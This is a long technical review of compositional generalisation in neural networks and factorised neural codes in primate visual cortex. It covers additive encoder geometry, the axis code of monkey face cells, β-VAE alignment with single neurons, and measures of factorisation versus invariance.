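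Knowing the combining function makes the spot task much easier. A round, blurred spot is the pixel-by-pixel product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe. A model with this multiplication built in has to learn only 2N stripes, and the images around the missing region contain enough information to learn them. An ordinary decoder also has to learn the multiplication, but it can fit the training images without learning it. For photographs, nobody can write down the full combining function, so the guarantee is harder to apply.

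*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalisation that applies to any neural network, even without a known combining function. The training data and regularisation must together lead to an unambiguous representation with nothing superfluous in it. According to the paper, the assumptions of Wiedemer and colleagues typically imply this condition. The more general result is less practical because it describes a property the representation must have without supplying a combining function that would produce it.

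### What the theorem assumes

Stability is the most demanding assumption, because it requires readouts trained on different combinations to agree exactly on every probability, while most users only need the right answer. In the two-by-two case, suppose the blue circle is at (2.5, 2.5) instead of (2, 2), so that the code is no longer an exact sum. A readout trained on any three of the four images still classifies the fourth correctly, although its probabilities depend on which three were used for training. A code can therefore generalise without meeting the theorem's conditions exactly. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work.

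The theory's restriction to linear readouts still covers most classifiers, because most end in a linear layer and all the earlier layers can be treated as part of the encoder. The conditions then apply to the input of the last layer. An earlier layer may hold the mixed code, for instance, as long as later layers multiply its entries and recover the shape. The theorem therefore does not require a disentangled bottleneck in the middle of a network, and the spot task shows that having one does not guarantee success.

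This argument works only if the earlier layers stay fixed while the readout trains on different sets of combinations. Researchers usually train an encoder once, on one collection of images, and a different collection would have produced a different encoder. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out what happens if the encoder changes too. Their theorem is therefore closest to Dittadi and colleagues' robot finger study, where the test images were new to the predictor but the encoder had seen similar ones.

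Most real factors have more than two values, and the proof that the geometry is necessary doesn't cover them. For these factors, the researchers test the natural extension, in which each value has its own vector and steps between values of different factors are perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues show that if a code is already a sum of value vectors, a well-chosen set of combinations is enough to work out all the vectors. One could then calculate the codes of the missing combinations and train a readout on them. But they note that ordinary training on the observed combinations doesn't necessarily give the right readout in this case.

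### The geometry of large pretrained encoders

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely large encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families follow this pattern on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, which contains photorealistic renderings of animals. To estimate the part of the code that belongs to a factor value, they averaged the codes of all images with that value. They then rebuilt each image's code as a sum of its parts and calculated R², the share of the variation that the sums explain. Before calculating R², they kept only the directions that linear readouts use and rescaled them so that a few strong directions could not dominate the score.

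The pretrained encoders scored between about 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means that the code is exactly a sum of separate parts. They all scored higher than the random baseline, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 depending on the dataset. The codes are therefore partly additive, but a large share of the variation depends on how the factors combine.

The steps for different factors were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel). Steps within a single factor were much more alike, at 0.53 to 0.55. Directions in a code with many entries tend to be nearly perpendicular by chance, so an encoder with random weights serves as a baseline. Its average similarity between factors was 0.32, so training brought the directions closer to perpendicular.

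To test whether encoders with more of this structure generalise better, Uselis and colleagues trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on another 10%. Encoders with higher R² scores were consistently more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three datasets. The pattern held when they trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, and when they replaced the trained readouts with text descriptions, which CLIP and similar models can use to classify images directly.

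But a moderate R² gives little information about any particular combination. On a rescaled measure of this kind, the two-by-two code with an interaction scores about 0.59, near the top of the range for the pretrained encoders, yet both of its readouts fail on the blue circle. The code with the blue circle at (2.5, 2.5) scores about 0.99. With many factors and values, readouts can be accurate on average and still make errors on some combinations.

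The link between R² and accuracy is also a correlation across encoders that differ in size, training data and objective. An encoder that represents the factors more clearly could score higher on both measures, even if the additive structure doesn't cause the higher accuracy. The combinations were new to the readouts, but encoders trained on huge collections of images may have seen them before. The results support the theory's account of which codes let readouts transfer, but they are weaker evidence about images unlike anything the encoder has seen.

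### More images or more combinations

If a code is exactly a sum of one part per factor, very few combinations determine it. With k factors of n values each, the minimum is 1 + k(n − 1), so six factors with ten values each require only 55 well-chosen combinations out of a million. Without this structure, the code of an unseen combination could have any value, and more images of familiar combinations would not determine it.

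The practical question is whether training on more data produces this structure. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh showed in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that additive codes are sufficient for compositional generalisation with two factors. In their 2026 experiments on synthetic data, which extended this work to more factors, networks trained with standard classification losses developed additive codes with perpendicular steps, especially as the number of factors grew. This suggests that training a network to recognise many factors at once makes it more likely to separate them.

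Other results, including those of Madan and colleagues on category and viewpoint, suggest that generalisation depends on the variety of combinations in the training data rather than the number of images. In the spot task, a few stripes replaced many spots because each stripe isolated one coordinate.

Training for longer on the same data seems to help little. Camposampiero and colleagues trained some of their networks for up to 240 times as many steps, to check whether generalisation would appear late in training, and got similar results. Giving every factor its own network did help, raising accuracy by an average of 21.38% over the best ordinary design. Networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch. However, ImageNet is small by current standards and its labels concern object categories, so this result may not apply to encoders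 trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

Those encoders have seen far more images and combinations, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped them. Scale has not removed the problem. Uselis and colleagues cite several studies in which CLIP and similar models often failed on unusual combinations of familiar things. The encoders they tested had similar R² scores, well below 1.

### Reading what changed and where

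*Support×Operation Factorization* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much can depend on the readout even when the encoder is large and fixed. The researchers gave frozen encoders pairs of images that differed by one edit. The edit changed the hue, inverted the colours or added stripes in one of three regions, such as the floor, the wall or the object. A readout received the patch-by-patch difference between the two codes and had to identify both the region and the edit. Each test left one of the nine combinations out of training, so a readout might train on hue changes on the floor and stripes on the wall, but never on stripes on the floor.

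Their structured readout first learns which patches belong to which region. It then calculates

score(region, edit) = amount of change in the region × probability of that edit

The probability comes from the kind of change in the region, after rescaling to remove its size. Because the formula handles "where" and "what" separately, it can score a pairing that was absent from training. Wang and colleagues tested two versions. In one, each training label specified a region and an edit. In the other, the labels only numbered the eight combinations, and the readout had to learn how they fit into a grid.

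The table shows accuracy on the missing combinations when the codes come from DINOv3. Random guessing would give about 11%. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, and MuJoCo is a physics simulator that rendered the third set of scenes.

| Readout | Shapes3D | COCO | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, grid supplied | 87.4% | 79.9% | 45.2% |
| Structured, grid learned | 76.9% | 76.2% | 56.9% |
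| Attention network | 16.0% | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Small neural network | 5.6% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The two ordinary readouts received separate labels for region and edit but scored near or below chance in almost every case. A score below chance suggests that they had learned to classify new pairings as familiar ones. On COCO, the structured readout reached 50.3% from raw pixels and 57.3% from an encoder with random weights, far above the ordinary readouts with DINOv3. The pretrained code raised the structured readout's score by more than 20 points, so both the code and the readout mattered.

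In the MuJoCo scenes, with the grid supplied, the readout identified stripes almost perfectly, but its accuracy on hue changes was only 9% to 28%. The stripes were an overlay on the rendered image, while the hue changes and inversions altered the object's material before rendering. Changing the encoder to SigLIP2 didn't help, although SigLIP2 did about as well as DINOv3 on COCO. Wang and colleagues suspect that material changes leave less distinct traces in the code, but they could not rule out other causes.

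They also found a flaw in a common way of scoring such tests. When a readout learns its own grid, someone has to match the grid's slots to the real edits afterwards. If two edits can share a slot, the readout can get credit for both without telling them apart. Requiring a separate slot for each edit lowered the MuJoCo score from 79.0% to 56.9%, but this stricter scoring made hardly any difference on Shapes3D and COCO.

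The poor results of the ordinary readouts do not necessarily contradict the success of linear readouts in the tests by Uselis and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Uselis and colleagues scored each factor separately and averaged the results, while Wang and colleagues required the region and the edit to be right together. The inputs also differed, since Uselis and colleagues used a code for a whole image and Wang and colleagues used the difference between two images. Even if a linear readout can identify the objects and colours in a picture from its code, identifying which change happened where may require a more structured readout.

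## How monkey face cells encode shape and appearance

The theorem from Uselis and colleagues requires a code in which each factor adds its own vector. Some cells in the monkey brain seem to encode faces in roughly this way. Duan and colleagues cited findings about these cells as an inspiration for their two-code classifier, on the grounds that separate regions of the brain represent a face's shape and appearance.

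The main evidence comes from Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They recorded from face patches, small regions of the inferotemporal (IT) cortex whose cells respond mainly to faces. Two of these patches, ML and MF, lie in the middle of IT. A third, AM, lies further forward and appears to be the last stage of face processing in IT.

### Two thousand faces and 205 cells

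Chang and Tsao made their faces with an active appearance model, which they built from photographs of 200 people with 58 landmarks on each face. They kept the first 25 principal components for shape and the first 25 for appearance, so each face is a list of 50 numbers, f, and the average face is all zeros. They drew 2,000 such lists at random and turned each into a picture. Shape and appearance therefore varied independently, although they correlate in real faces.

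Two monkeys saw each picture for 150 ms, three to five times, while electrodes recorded from 106 cells in ML and MF and 99 cells in AM. For each face, Chang and Tsao counted a cell's spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) between 50 and 300 ms after the face appeared. They then averaged the 2,000 lists, weighting each face by the number of spikes it produced. The result, called the spike-triggered average, points from the average face towards the faces that produce the most spikes. This direction is the cell's axis. To a good approximation, the cell's response r is

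r = c·f + c₀

where the weights c lie along the axis and c₀ is the response to the average face.

Suppose a face had only one shape number and one appearance number, and a cell had c = (2, 6) and c₀ = 10:

| Face (shape, appearance) | Calculation | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10 + 2 + 6 | 18 |
| (1, −1) | 10 + 2 − 6 | 6 |
| (−1, 1) | 10 − 2 + 6 | 14 |
| (−1, −1) | 10 − 2 − 6 | 2 |

The four faces produce 40 spikes in all. The shape entry of the spike-triggered average is (18 + 6 − 14 − 2)/40 = 0.2, and the appearance entry is (18 − 6 + 14 − 2)/40 = 0.6. The average therefore points in the same direction as c.

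### Faces that a cell can't tell apart

Changing the average face by (0.5, 1.5), a step along the axis, raises the cell's response from 10 to 10 + 1 + 9 = 20. A step of the same length at a right angle to the axis, (1.5, −0.5), leaves the response at 10 + 3 − 3 = 10, because the effects of the shape and appearance changes cancel in the weighted sum. In the full 50-dimensional space, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting a given cell's response.

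Other cells have other axes, so a change that doesn't affect one cell's response will alter the responses of others. Chang and Tsao could therefore use linear regression to recover the 50 numbers from the responses of the whole population. Out of 40 candidate faces, the recovered numbers were closest to the correct one about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

In a rival account, each cell has a preferred face, or exemplar, and responds less the further a face is from it. Researchers had earlier recorded AM cells that responded to only a few individuals, which seemed to support this account. If the exemplar in the small example is (1, 3), the average face is 3.16 away from it, and the faces at (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5) are each 3.54 away. An exemplar cell would therefore respond less to these two faces than to the average face, while an axis cell would respond equally to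 all three.

Chang and Tsao tested this directly on 22 AM cells. They measured each cell's axis during the recording session, generated 144 new faces that varied along the axis and at a right angle to it, and showed them to the monkey. Responses varied only 8.5% as much at a right angle to the axis as along it. In a separate analysis of the original 2,000 faces, even the AM cells that responded to very few faces showed little variation in response at a right angle to their axes. Their responses rise steeply near one end of the axis. Any face far enough along it produces spikes, so the few effective faces need not resemble one another.

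They also predicted the responses of 32 cells to 100 faces that they had not used to fit the models:

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Axis in shape and appearance coordinates | 57% |
| Exemplar in the same coordinates | 42% |
| Axis in components of whole, unwarped photographs | 30% |
| Units of a network trained to recognise faces | 30% |

Cells respond a little differently each time the monkey sees the same image, so even a perfect model could have explained only about 71%. The third model is also linear and also uses 50 numbers, so its low score suggests that separating shape from appearance matters. However, the shape and appearance coordinates had an advantage because the test faces were generated from them.

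Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary of the same title, dispute the claim that this work "cracked the code" for recognising faces. They point out that researchers had long proposed that populations of cells represent individual faces, and they call the idea of one cell for each face a straw man. This is a fair objection to the publicity, but the exemplar model in the table allows each cell to respond to many faces in varying degrees, and it still fits worse than the axis model.

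Chang and Tsao also argue that axis cells give a more robust code than exemplar cells. They trained a simple network to identify 200 faces from simulated cells and added heavy noise to the cells' responses. When the faces varied in more than three dimensions, the network made fewer errors with axis cells. It could average over many axis cells, but relied mostly on one exemplar cell per face. The simulation tested robustness to noise in the cells' responses. It did not include altered images, so it provides no evidence about robustness to image corruptions, new styles or unseen combinations.

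### Separate regions for shape and appearance?

Chang and Tsao measured each cell's preference with the index

(S − A) / (S + A)

where S is the length of the shape part of the spike-triggered average and A is the length of the appearance part. A cell that responds only to shape scores 1, and a cell that responds only to appearance scores −1. The cell in the example scores (0.2 − 0.6)/(0.2 + 0.6) = −0.5.

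Most cells in ML and MF were tuned more strongly to shape, while AM cells tended to be tuned more strongly to appearance. The difference between the averages was highly significant, and the index was stable when Chang and Tsao calculated it from separate halves of the faces. But the difference is one of degree, and calling these separate regions for shape and appearance would overstate it. Adding the data from ML and MF improved the faces they reconstructed from AM, and cells from the two groups together identified faces better than an equal number from either group alone.

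ML and MF come before AM in the same hierarchy, although the phrase also suggests two parallel pathways, like the two codes in Duan and colleagues' classifier. Turning the head moves the landmarks, so it changes the shape numbers much more than the appearance numbers. Chang and Tsao therefore interpret AM's weaker response to shape as tolerance to changes in viewpoint and other deformations. They tested 46 AM cells with faces in profile and found that a cell's weights on the appearance dimensions were similar for frontal and profile views. The change from the middle patches to AM may thus partly reflect increasing invariance rather than the separation of shape from appearance.

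Ibáñez-Berganza, Lucibello and colleagues (2024), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation*, describe the finding as "two separate neural populations", which is also too clear-cut. They note that the appearance numbers also contain some information about three-dimensional shape, because shading depends on the face's relief.

Their own contribution is a possible reason for separating shape from appearance. They calculated how many bits it takes to store a set of faces, including the components needed to redraw them. Storing the landmarks separately takes extra bits, but once the landmarks are aligned across faces, neighbouring pixels are easier to predict from one another and take fewer bits to store. This can save more bits than the landmarks add, especially for high-resolution images and for known faces with new expressions. They compared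 the separation only with components of whole photographs, so they showed that it is efficient but not that it is the most efficient code available.

If every cell computes a weighted sum, the population's code has the additive form in the theorem from Uselis and colleagues. The theorem also requires perpendicular steps, and the steps would be exactly perpendicular if each cell responded to only one of the two factors. Cells like the one in the example respond to both, so their effects would have to balance across the population for the steps to be perpendicular. Chang and Tsao did not measure this balance.

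### Matching single cells to entries of a β-VAE

An axis code does not require each cell to encode a single factor. On average, each cell in Chang and Tsao's experiment responded significantly to about six of the 50 dimensions. But those dimensions are principal components, which need not correspond to anything a person would name, so a cell that responds to six of them may still encode a single meaningful factor.

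Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for such factors with β-VAEs, the autoencoders whose training penalty favours independent entries. They used the responses of 159 AM cells to 2,100 photographs of real faces, all frontal and in greyscale. For each cell, they fitted a regression that predicts its response from the entries of the code and sets unnecessary weights to zero. The cell's alignment score is the completeness part of the DCI score, with cells in place of factors. If p_d is entry d's share of the total weight and D is the number of entries, it equals

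1 + Σ_d p_d · log_D(p_d)

A cell that depends on a single entry scores 1. With four entries, a cell that depends equally on two of them scores 0.5. The overall score gives more weight to cells with larger regression weights.

The score depends on how the axes of the code are rotated. For the cell with weights (2, 6), a code that stores shape and appearance separately scores about 0.19, because the cell's response depends on both entries. Rotating the code so that its first entry is (shape + 3 × appearance)/√10 raises the score to 1. Both codes contain the same information and predict the cell equally well.

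Higgins and colleagues compared the β-VAEs with several other models:

- An ordinary autoencoder and a standard VAE tested whether reconstruction was enough.
- Principal and independent component analysis tested simpler ways to find directions in the data.
- A classifier with the β-VAE's encoder, and VGG-Face, a larger face-recognition network, tested training with labels.
- The active appearance model represented the best hand-built alternative.

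The β-VAEs had higher alignment scores than all of these, and scored about as high as small groups of real AM cells used in place of a model. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the recorded cells with random mixtures of them, the β-VAE scores fell almost to the level of random codes. The β-VAEs therefore matched individual cells, not just the information in the population.

They also trained 400 β-VAEs, with ten random seeds for each of 40 values of β. Across these models, the correlation between disentanglement and alignment was 0.96. Their disentanglement score, which requires no labels, measures how well a model's entries match those of models trained with the same β but different seeds, ignoring order and sign. They treat close agreement as a sign that a model has found the right factors.

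The way the alignment score is calculated may contribute to the correlation. Models with a larger β tend to use fewer entries, but D in the formula counts all the entries, used or not. If a model uses only 12 of its 50 entries, a cell that depends equally on all 12 still scores 1 − ln 12/ln 50 ≈ 0.36. Higgins and colleagues found that random codes with equally few active entries scored well below the trained β-VAEs, so this effect does not explain the high scores. It could still strengthen the correlation across models with different values of β, but they report that the correlation also held among models with the same β, where the effect should be smaller.

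The β-VAEs were trained on the faces the monkeys saw, flipped left to right. This gave them an advantage over VGG-Face, which was trained on nearly a million unrelated photographs. But the standard VAE, the ordinary autoencoder and the smaller classifier were trained on the same flipped faces, so the training images can't explain why the β-VAEs did better than those models. The overall pattern was the same on 62 faces left out of training.

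A cell that no β-VAE entry can predict doesn't lower the alignment score, so the score doesn't measure how much of the cells' activity the match explains. For about 10% of the cells, a single β-VAE entry explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the active appearance model. Chang and colleagues had earlier used the same recordings to compare face models, including several convolutional networks, and Ibáñez-Berganza and colleagues report that the active appearance model outperformed most of the networks. Higgins and colleagues found that the β-VAE could match the active appearance model when both used few dimensions, but that the full active appearance model explained more of the population's activity. They attribute the shortfall to their small set of training faces and found at least twice as many separate factors with a more suitable set.

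People could only partly recognise the factors. Three hundred participants watched faces change as one entry varied, and chose a label such as age, smiling or hair length. On average, 32% chose the most popular label for an entry, compared with 12% expected by chance. For the best entry, 70.5% did.

Higgins and colleagues also paired each entry of a β-VAE with one cell, predicted the entry from that cell alone, and passed the predictions to the decoder. Twelve cells were enough to reconstruct faces the model had not been trained on. The standard VAE needed 27 cells for reconstructions that people rated about equally good, and the ordinary autoencoder used 30 cells but produced worse reconstructions.

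These results support a different kind of separation from the split between shape and appearance. Ageing, for example, changes both the landmarks and the skin, so an entry that varies with age would combine shape and appearance. The active appearance model's lower alignment doesn't rule out a split into two blocks, because the model's axes within each block could be wrong.

### Scans of the human brain

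Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, used similar models with human brain scans. They trained a FactorVAE with 24 entries on photographs of celebrities and judged that 16 had a clear meaning, such as smile, skin tone or head rotation. The scans came from four people who each saw about 8,000 faces once and 20 test faces many times. A linear model predicted the activity of each small block of brain tissue from the 24 entries.

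In two face-selective areas, the FactorVAE predicted activity about as well as a standard VAE, and both did better than VGG-Face. This is little evidence on whether the brain separates the factors, because the two VAE codes had a canonical correlation of 0.92. A linear map could turn one code into something close to the other, so linear predictions from the two would be nearly the same. The scans also can't show whether single neurons encode single factors, because each block of tissue they measure contains a very large number of neurons.

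Separate factors did make the results easier to interpret. Lighting and image tone best predicted activity in the earlier occipital face area, while smile and skin tone helped predict activity in the later fusiform face area. Background also predicted activity in the fusiform face area. Soulos and Isik then tested what the scans revealed about identity by trying to tell the test faces apart using different sets of entries. The eight entries relevant to identity did almost as well as all 24. The eight entries without a clear meaning also contained some information about identity, but added nothing to the identity-relevant entries.

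### Ordinary networks and local features

An AM-like code can arise without training for disentanglement. Chang and Tsao trained a convolutional network to recognise 500 people from different angles. The units in its last layer were tuned much more strongly to appearance than to shape, and the axis model explained 80% of the variance in their responses, compared with 67.5% for the exemplar model. The network's code was similar in form to that of the real cells, but its units predicted those cells' responses rather poorly, as the earlier table shows.

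Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, applied the same shape and appearance index to the units of convolutional networks. The networks reproduced the properties of the anterior patches but not those of the middle ones. Training to recognise faces may therefore be enough to produce a preference for appearance, while the code in ML seems to require something these networks lacked. The result weakens the case that AM's axis code reflects a disentangling objective in the brain, although it doesn't address the match between single cells and β-VAE entries.

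*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (Waidmann et al., 2022) questions what the axes represent. The researchers made realistic pictures of macaques, swapping the eyes, mouth, head and body between individuals. Cells in AM and in AF, another anterior patch, responded mostly to local features and showed very little preference for particular combinations.

Most of the dimensions in Chang and Tsao's face space change several parts of the face at once. For example, the first shape dimension changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. In an analysis that uses these dimensions, a cell's axis will tend to look like a change to the whole face, even if the cell responds only to the eyes. But the lack of preference for combinations fits a weighted sum well, because in a sum the effect of the eyes doesn't depend on the mouth. The two studies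 therefore differ more on which features the cells respond to than on how the cells combine them.

### Axes that switch after a tenth of a second

The axis code might also be a special case of a code for objects in general. Vinken and colleagues supported this view in 2023. It holds that face cells respond to features that many objects share, and that faces happen to have a lot of them. If so, researchers should find the same axis for a cell whether they measure it with pictures of faces or of other objects.

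In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in ML and AM. They showed three monkeys more than a thousand faces each and 1,392 other objects, and described every image with 60 numbers from AlexNet, a network trained to classify objects. When they averaged over the whole response, a cell's axis measured with faces was almost unrelated to its axis measured with objects. The object axes consistently pointed towards the region of the space that faces occupy, while the face axes pointed in many directions. Neither axis could predict responses to the other kind of image.

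Between 50 and 100 ms after an image appeared, however, ML cells used similar axes for faces and objects, as the general account predicts. At about 100 ms, the face axes changed in less than 20 ms, while the object axes stayed the same. In the two main dimensions of the space, 62% of ML cells clearly reversed their preference, and 57% of AM cells did so slightly later. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. Some degraded faces still triggered the switch, even when the cells responded fairly weakly to them.

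Shi and colleagues conclude that the early axes are used to detect a face and the later ones to tell faces apart. A linear decoder trained on the early responses failed completely on the later ones, and vice versa. The early responses identified faces better when only a few cells were used, but the later responses did better with more cells.

This complicates the earlier results, which combined the two periods. Chang and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 ms, and Higgins and colleagues from 50 to 350 ms. If a cell's weight on some dimension is 4 in the first half of its response and −2 in the second, the average is 1, which describes neither half. The axes from both studies predict the total response, but the cells may not have been tuned to those axes at any moment. The one-to-one match with β-VAE entries might be stronger in one of the two periods or weaker in both.

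Familiarity can change the axes too. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, She and colleagues (2024) note that earlier work on the axis code used only unfamiliar faces. They compared familiar and unfamiliar faces in AM and two other face-selective areas. In the later part of the response, familiar faces produced fewer spikes on average, but the cells still distinguished individuals. Shi and colleagues describe the result as a late change of axis triggered by familiarity. The weights c in the axis equation therefore depend on how long ago the face appeared and whether the monkey knows it, so a readout with fixed weights would not suit every case.

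## Separate subspaces for object, pose and background in visual cortex and networks

The axis code describes how single cells respond to faces. Monkeys must also recognise other objects, such as apples and chairs, at many angles and against many backgrounds. For objects in general, neuroscientists have mostly studied whole populations of cells. They ask whether changes in object, pose and background move the population's activity in different directions. The points that activity can reach by moving along a given set of directions form a subspace, so they are asking whether each factor has its own subspace.

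### Untangling

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, treat the activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. About a million neurons carry the image from the eye to the brain, so a glimpse of a face is a point in a million-dimensional space. As the face turns, moves or comes closer, the point moves over a continuous curved surface called the object's manifold.

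The manifolds of two faces rarely touch, but at the retina they are folded around each other like two crumpled sheets of paper, so no flat boundary separates them. DiCarlo and Cox computed the manifolds of two model faces from 120 × 120 pixel images and found them badly tangled even with only mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. The retina's code contains enough information to tell the faces apart, but a linear readout can't extract it.

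For example, let θ be an object's pose, from −1 to 1, and suppose a two-entry code represents object A as (θ, θ²) and object B as (θ, θ² + 0.5). The two curves never meet, but no straight line separates them, because B's lowest point lies directly between two points on A's curve. If a later stage subtracts the square of the first entry from the second, A becomes (θ, 0) and B becomes (θ, 0.5). A boundary at 0.25 in the second entry now separates the objects, and the first entry still gives their pose.

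DiCarlo and Cox propose that the ventral stream (visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT) does something similar in stages. They focus on linear readouts partly because a single neuron can compute one by adding up weighted inputs and firing if the total passes a threshold. They and their collaborators had found that linear classifiers could identify an object's category from IT activity within 300 ms of the image's onset.

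On this account, individual cells don't need to be invariant. Many IT cells tolerate some change in position, size and pose, but the population can still carry information about pose. DiCarlo and Cox illustrate this with five imaginary objects in a seven-dimensional space. One projection of the space separates one object's manifold from the other four, and another lines up the poses of all five, so a readout could recover the pose without identifying the object.

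### Measuring factorisation and invariance

A population can therefore make objects linearly separable in two ways. It can respond less to pose, or it can respond to pose along directions that don't interfere with identity. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured the two separately. For a factor such as pose, let

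- a be the variance that pose causes within the subspace used by the other factors,
- b be the variance that pose causes outside it,
- c be the variance that the other factors cause.

Then

factorisation = 1 − a / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (a + b) / (a + b + c)

Factorisation is the share of the variance caused by pose that lies outside the directions in which the other factors vary. Invariance is high when pose causes little variance overall.

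| Code | a | b | c | Factorisation of pose | Invariance to pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose in its own directions | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pose in the identity directions | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hardly any response to pose | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

The first two codes respond equally strongly to pose, but in the second, turning an object can cause a linear readout to misclassify it as a different object. The third avoids most of this interference by discarding most of the pose information.

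Lindsey and Issa find the other factors' subspace by averaging the responses to several versions of each scene that differ only in pose, which removes most of pose's effect. They then run a principal component analysis on the averages and keep the components that explain 90% of the variance. Because that threshold is arbitrary, they also report a second score that doesn't need one, which compares the covariance matrix that pose produces with the one the other factors produce. It gave similar results.

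The score does not depend on how the factors are distributed across cells. The rotated code for squares and circles gets a perfect 1, as does a code with one cell per factor. The score also does not require a change of colour to have the same effect on every object, as the theorem from Uselis and colleagues does. Suppose a code has three entries, one for shape, one for the colour of squares (0 if the object is a circle) and one for the colour of circles (0 if it is a square). Shape and colour both score 1, because they never share a direction. But a colour readout trained only on squares would use the second entry, which is 0 for every circle. A readout can therefore fail on unseen combinations even when the factorisation score is high.

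### From V4 to IT

Lindsey and Issa first applied the measures to existing recordings from macaques. The monkeys saw images in which the object varied independently of its pose and background. Electrodes recorded from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT, with several neighbouring neurons contributing to the signal at each site. In both areas, object identity was more factorised from the other variables than in a control with shuffled object labels. Both factorisation and invariance were higher in IT than in V4.

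Because both rose together, the recordings alone don't show which of them makes objects easier to recognise. Lindsey and Issa separated the two by altering the recorded data. They computed the average response to each of the 64 object classes, then rotated these averages so that the main differences between classes pointed along the directions in which images of the same class vary most. Each image kept its deviation from its class average:

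new response = rotated class average + (response − class average)

Suppose two classes have averages at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and pose spreads each class evenly along the second entry, up to 3 in either direction. The first entry separates the classes perfectly. Rotating the averages to (0, −2) and (0, 2) changes neither the distance between them nor the spread from pose, so invariance is unchanged. But the second entry now runs from −5 to 1 for one class and from −1 to 5 for the other. The best boundary, at 0, misclassifies one image in six.

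In the real data, too, invariance stayed the same while factorisation fell, and a classifier became significantly worse at naming the object class in both V4 and IT. Invariance alone therefore can't account for how well these areas support object recognition. The rotation is drastic, however, because it lines up identity with the worst possible directions. The result shows that a badly arranged code would be much less useful, but it is little guide to how much of IT's advantage over V4 comes from the modest rise in factorisation.

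### Networks compared with twelve datasets

The recordings varied too few factors for further analysis, and no large dataset contained visual responses to scenes that varied systematically in many factors, as Lindsey notes in slides for a talk on the work. Lindsey and Issa therefore turned to deep networks, which can process any number of images. If networks with more factorised codes are consistently better at predicting brain activity, this would be indirect evidence that the brain's code is factorised too.

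Their collection included networks trained to classify objects, others trained to give similar codes to altered copies of an image (contrastive learning), and others trained on different tasks, such as adding colour to grey pictures. They made ten versions of each of 100 scenes for each of four factors, 4,000 images in all. They then measured how well each network matched 12 datasets, six from macaques and six from humans. Each species had two datasets from V4, two from higher visual cortex (IT in the macaques) and two on behaviour. For neurons and brain scans, they measured neural predictivity, which is how well a linear regression from the network's code predicted the recorded responses. For behaviour, they measured how closely the network's pattern of errors resembled that of people or monkeys.

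| Factor | How the images varied | Link between factorisation and the match | Link between invariance and the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pose | Rotation about three axes, position and size | Positive | None or negative |
| Camera viewpoint | Crops at 20–100% of the image's size | Positive | None or negative |
| Background | Ten different backgrounds | Positive | Positive |
| Lighting | Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Positive | Positive |

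For single cells in IT, the correlation across networks was 0.70 with factorisation of pose and −0.09 with invariance to pose. For human errors, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.66, respectively. Trained networks had higher factorisation for all four factors than a network with random weights. They were usually more invariant to background and lighting, but less invariant to pose and viewpoint.

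IT cells respond to pose, which is probably why invariance to pose doesn't help. A regression can ignore information that a cell doesn't use, but it can't restore information that the network has discarded. Backgrounds and lighting seem to matter less to these cells, so a network loses little by discarding them. The abstract of Lindsey and Issa's 2023 preprint described invariance to pose and viewpoint as negatively associated with the match, while the published version says more cautiously that invariance was less consistently associated with it.

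Factorisation also helped to explain why networks that classify objects better predict IT better only up to a point, after which the relation weakens or even reverses. Lindsey and Issa compared networks with two datasets from monkey IT and two from the corresponding human areas, each in two ways. The correlation between classification accuracy and the match to brain data ranged from −0.10 to 0.37. Combining accuracy with factorisation of pose raised the correlation to between 0.47 and 0.89. It still improved when they fitted the combination on 80% of the networks and tested it on the rest.

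The main result also held for ResNet-50 networks alone, and with factorisation measured from ordinary video instead of edited images. The factors still need to be interpreted with caution, because "viewpoint" is a crop of a flat picture and "lighting" is a change of colour and contrast. Contrastive networks such as SimCLR and MoCo train on the same kinds of crops and colour changes, so their scores for these two factors may partly reflect that training.

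### What the match can and can't measure

*eLife* published the reviews alongside Lindsey and Issa's paper. The most serious objection to the first version was that neural predictivity can't detect whether a code's factors use perpendicular directions, which was the property they were studying. Soulos and Isik's brain scans had the same limitation, because a linear regression can compensate for a skewed code.

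The reviewer recommended comparing dissimilarities instead. This method measures how much the network's responses to each pair of images differ, does the same for the brain's responses, and checks whether the two sets of differences agree. The comparison is sensitive to angles. While expanding this analysis, Lindsey and Issa found a bug that had affected it for a few datasets. In the corrected results, factorisation was at least as good as classification accuracy at predicting which networks resembled V4 and IT.

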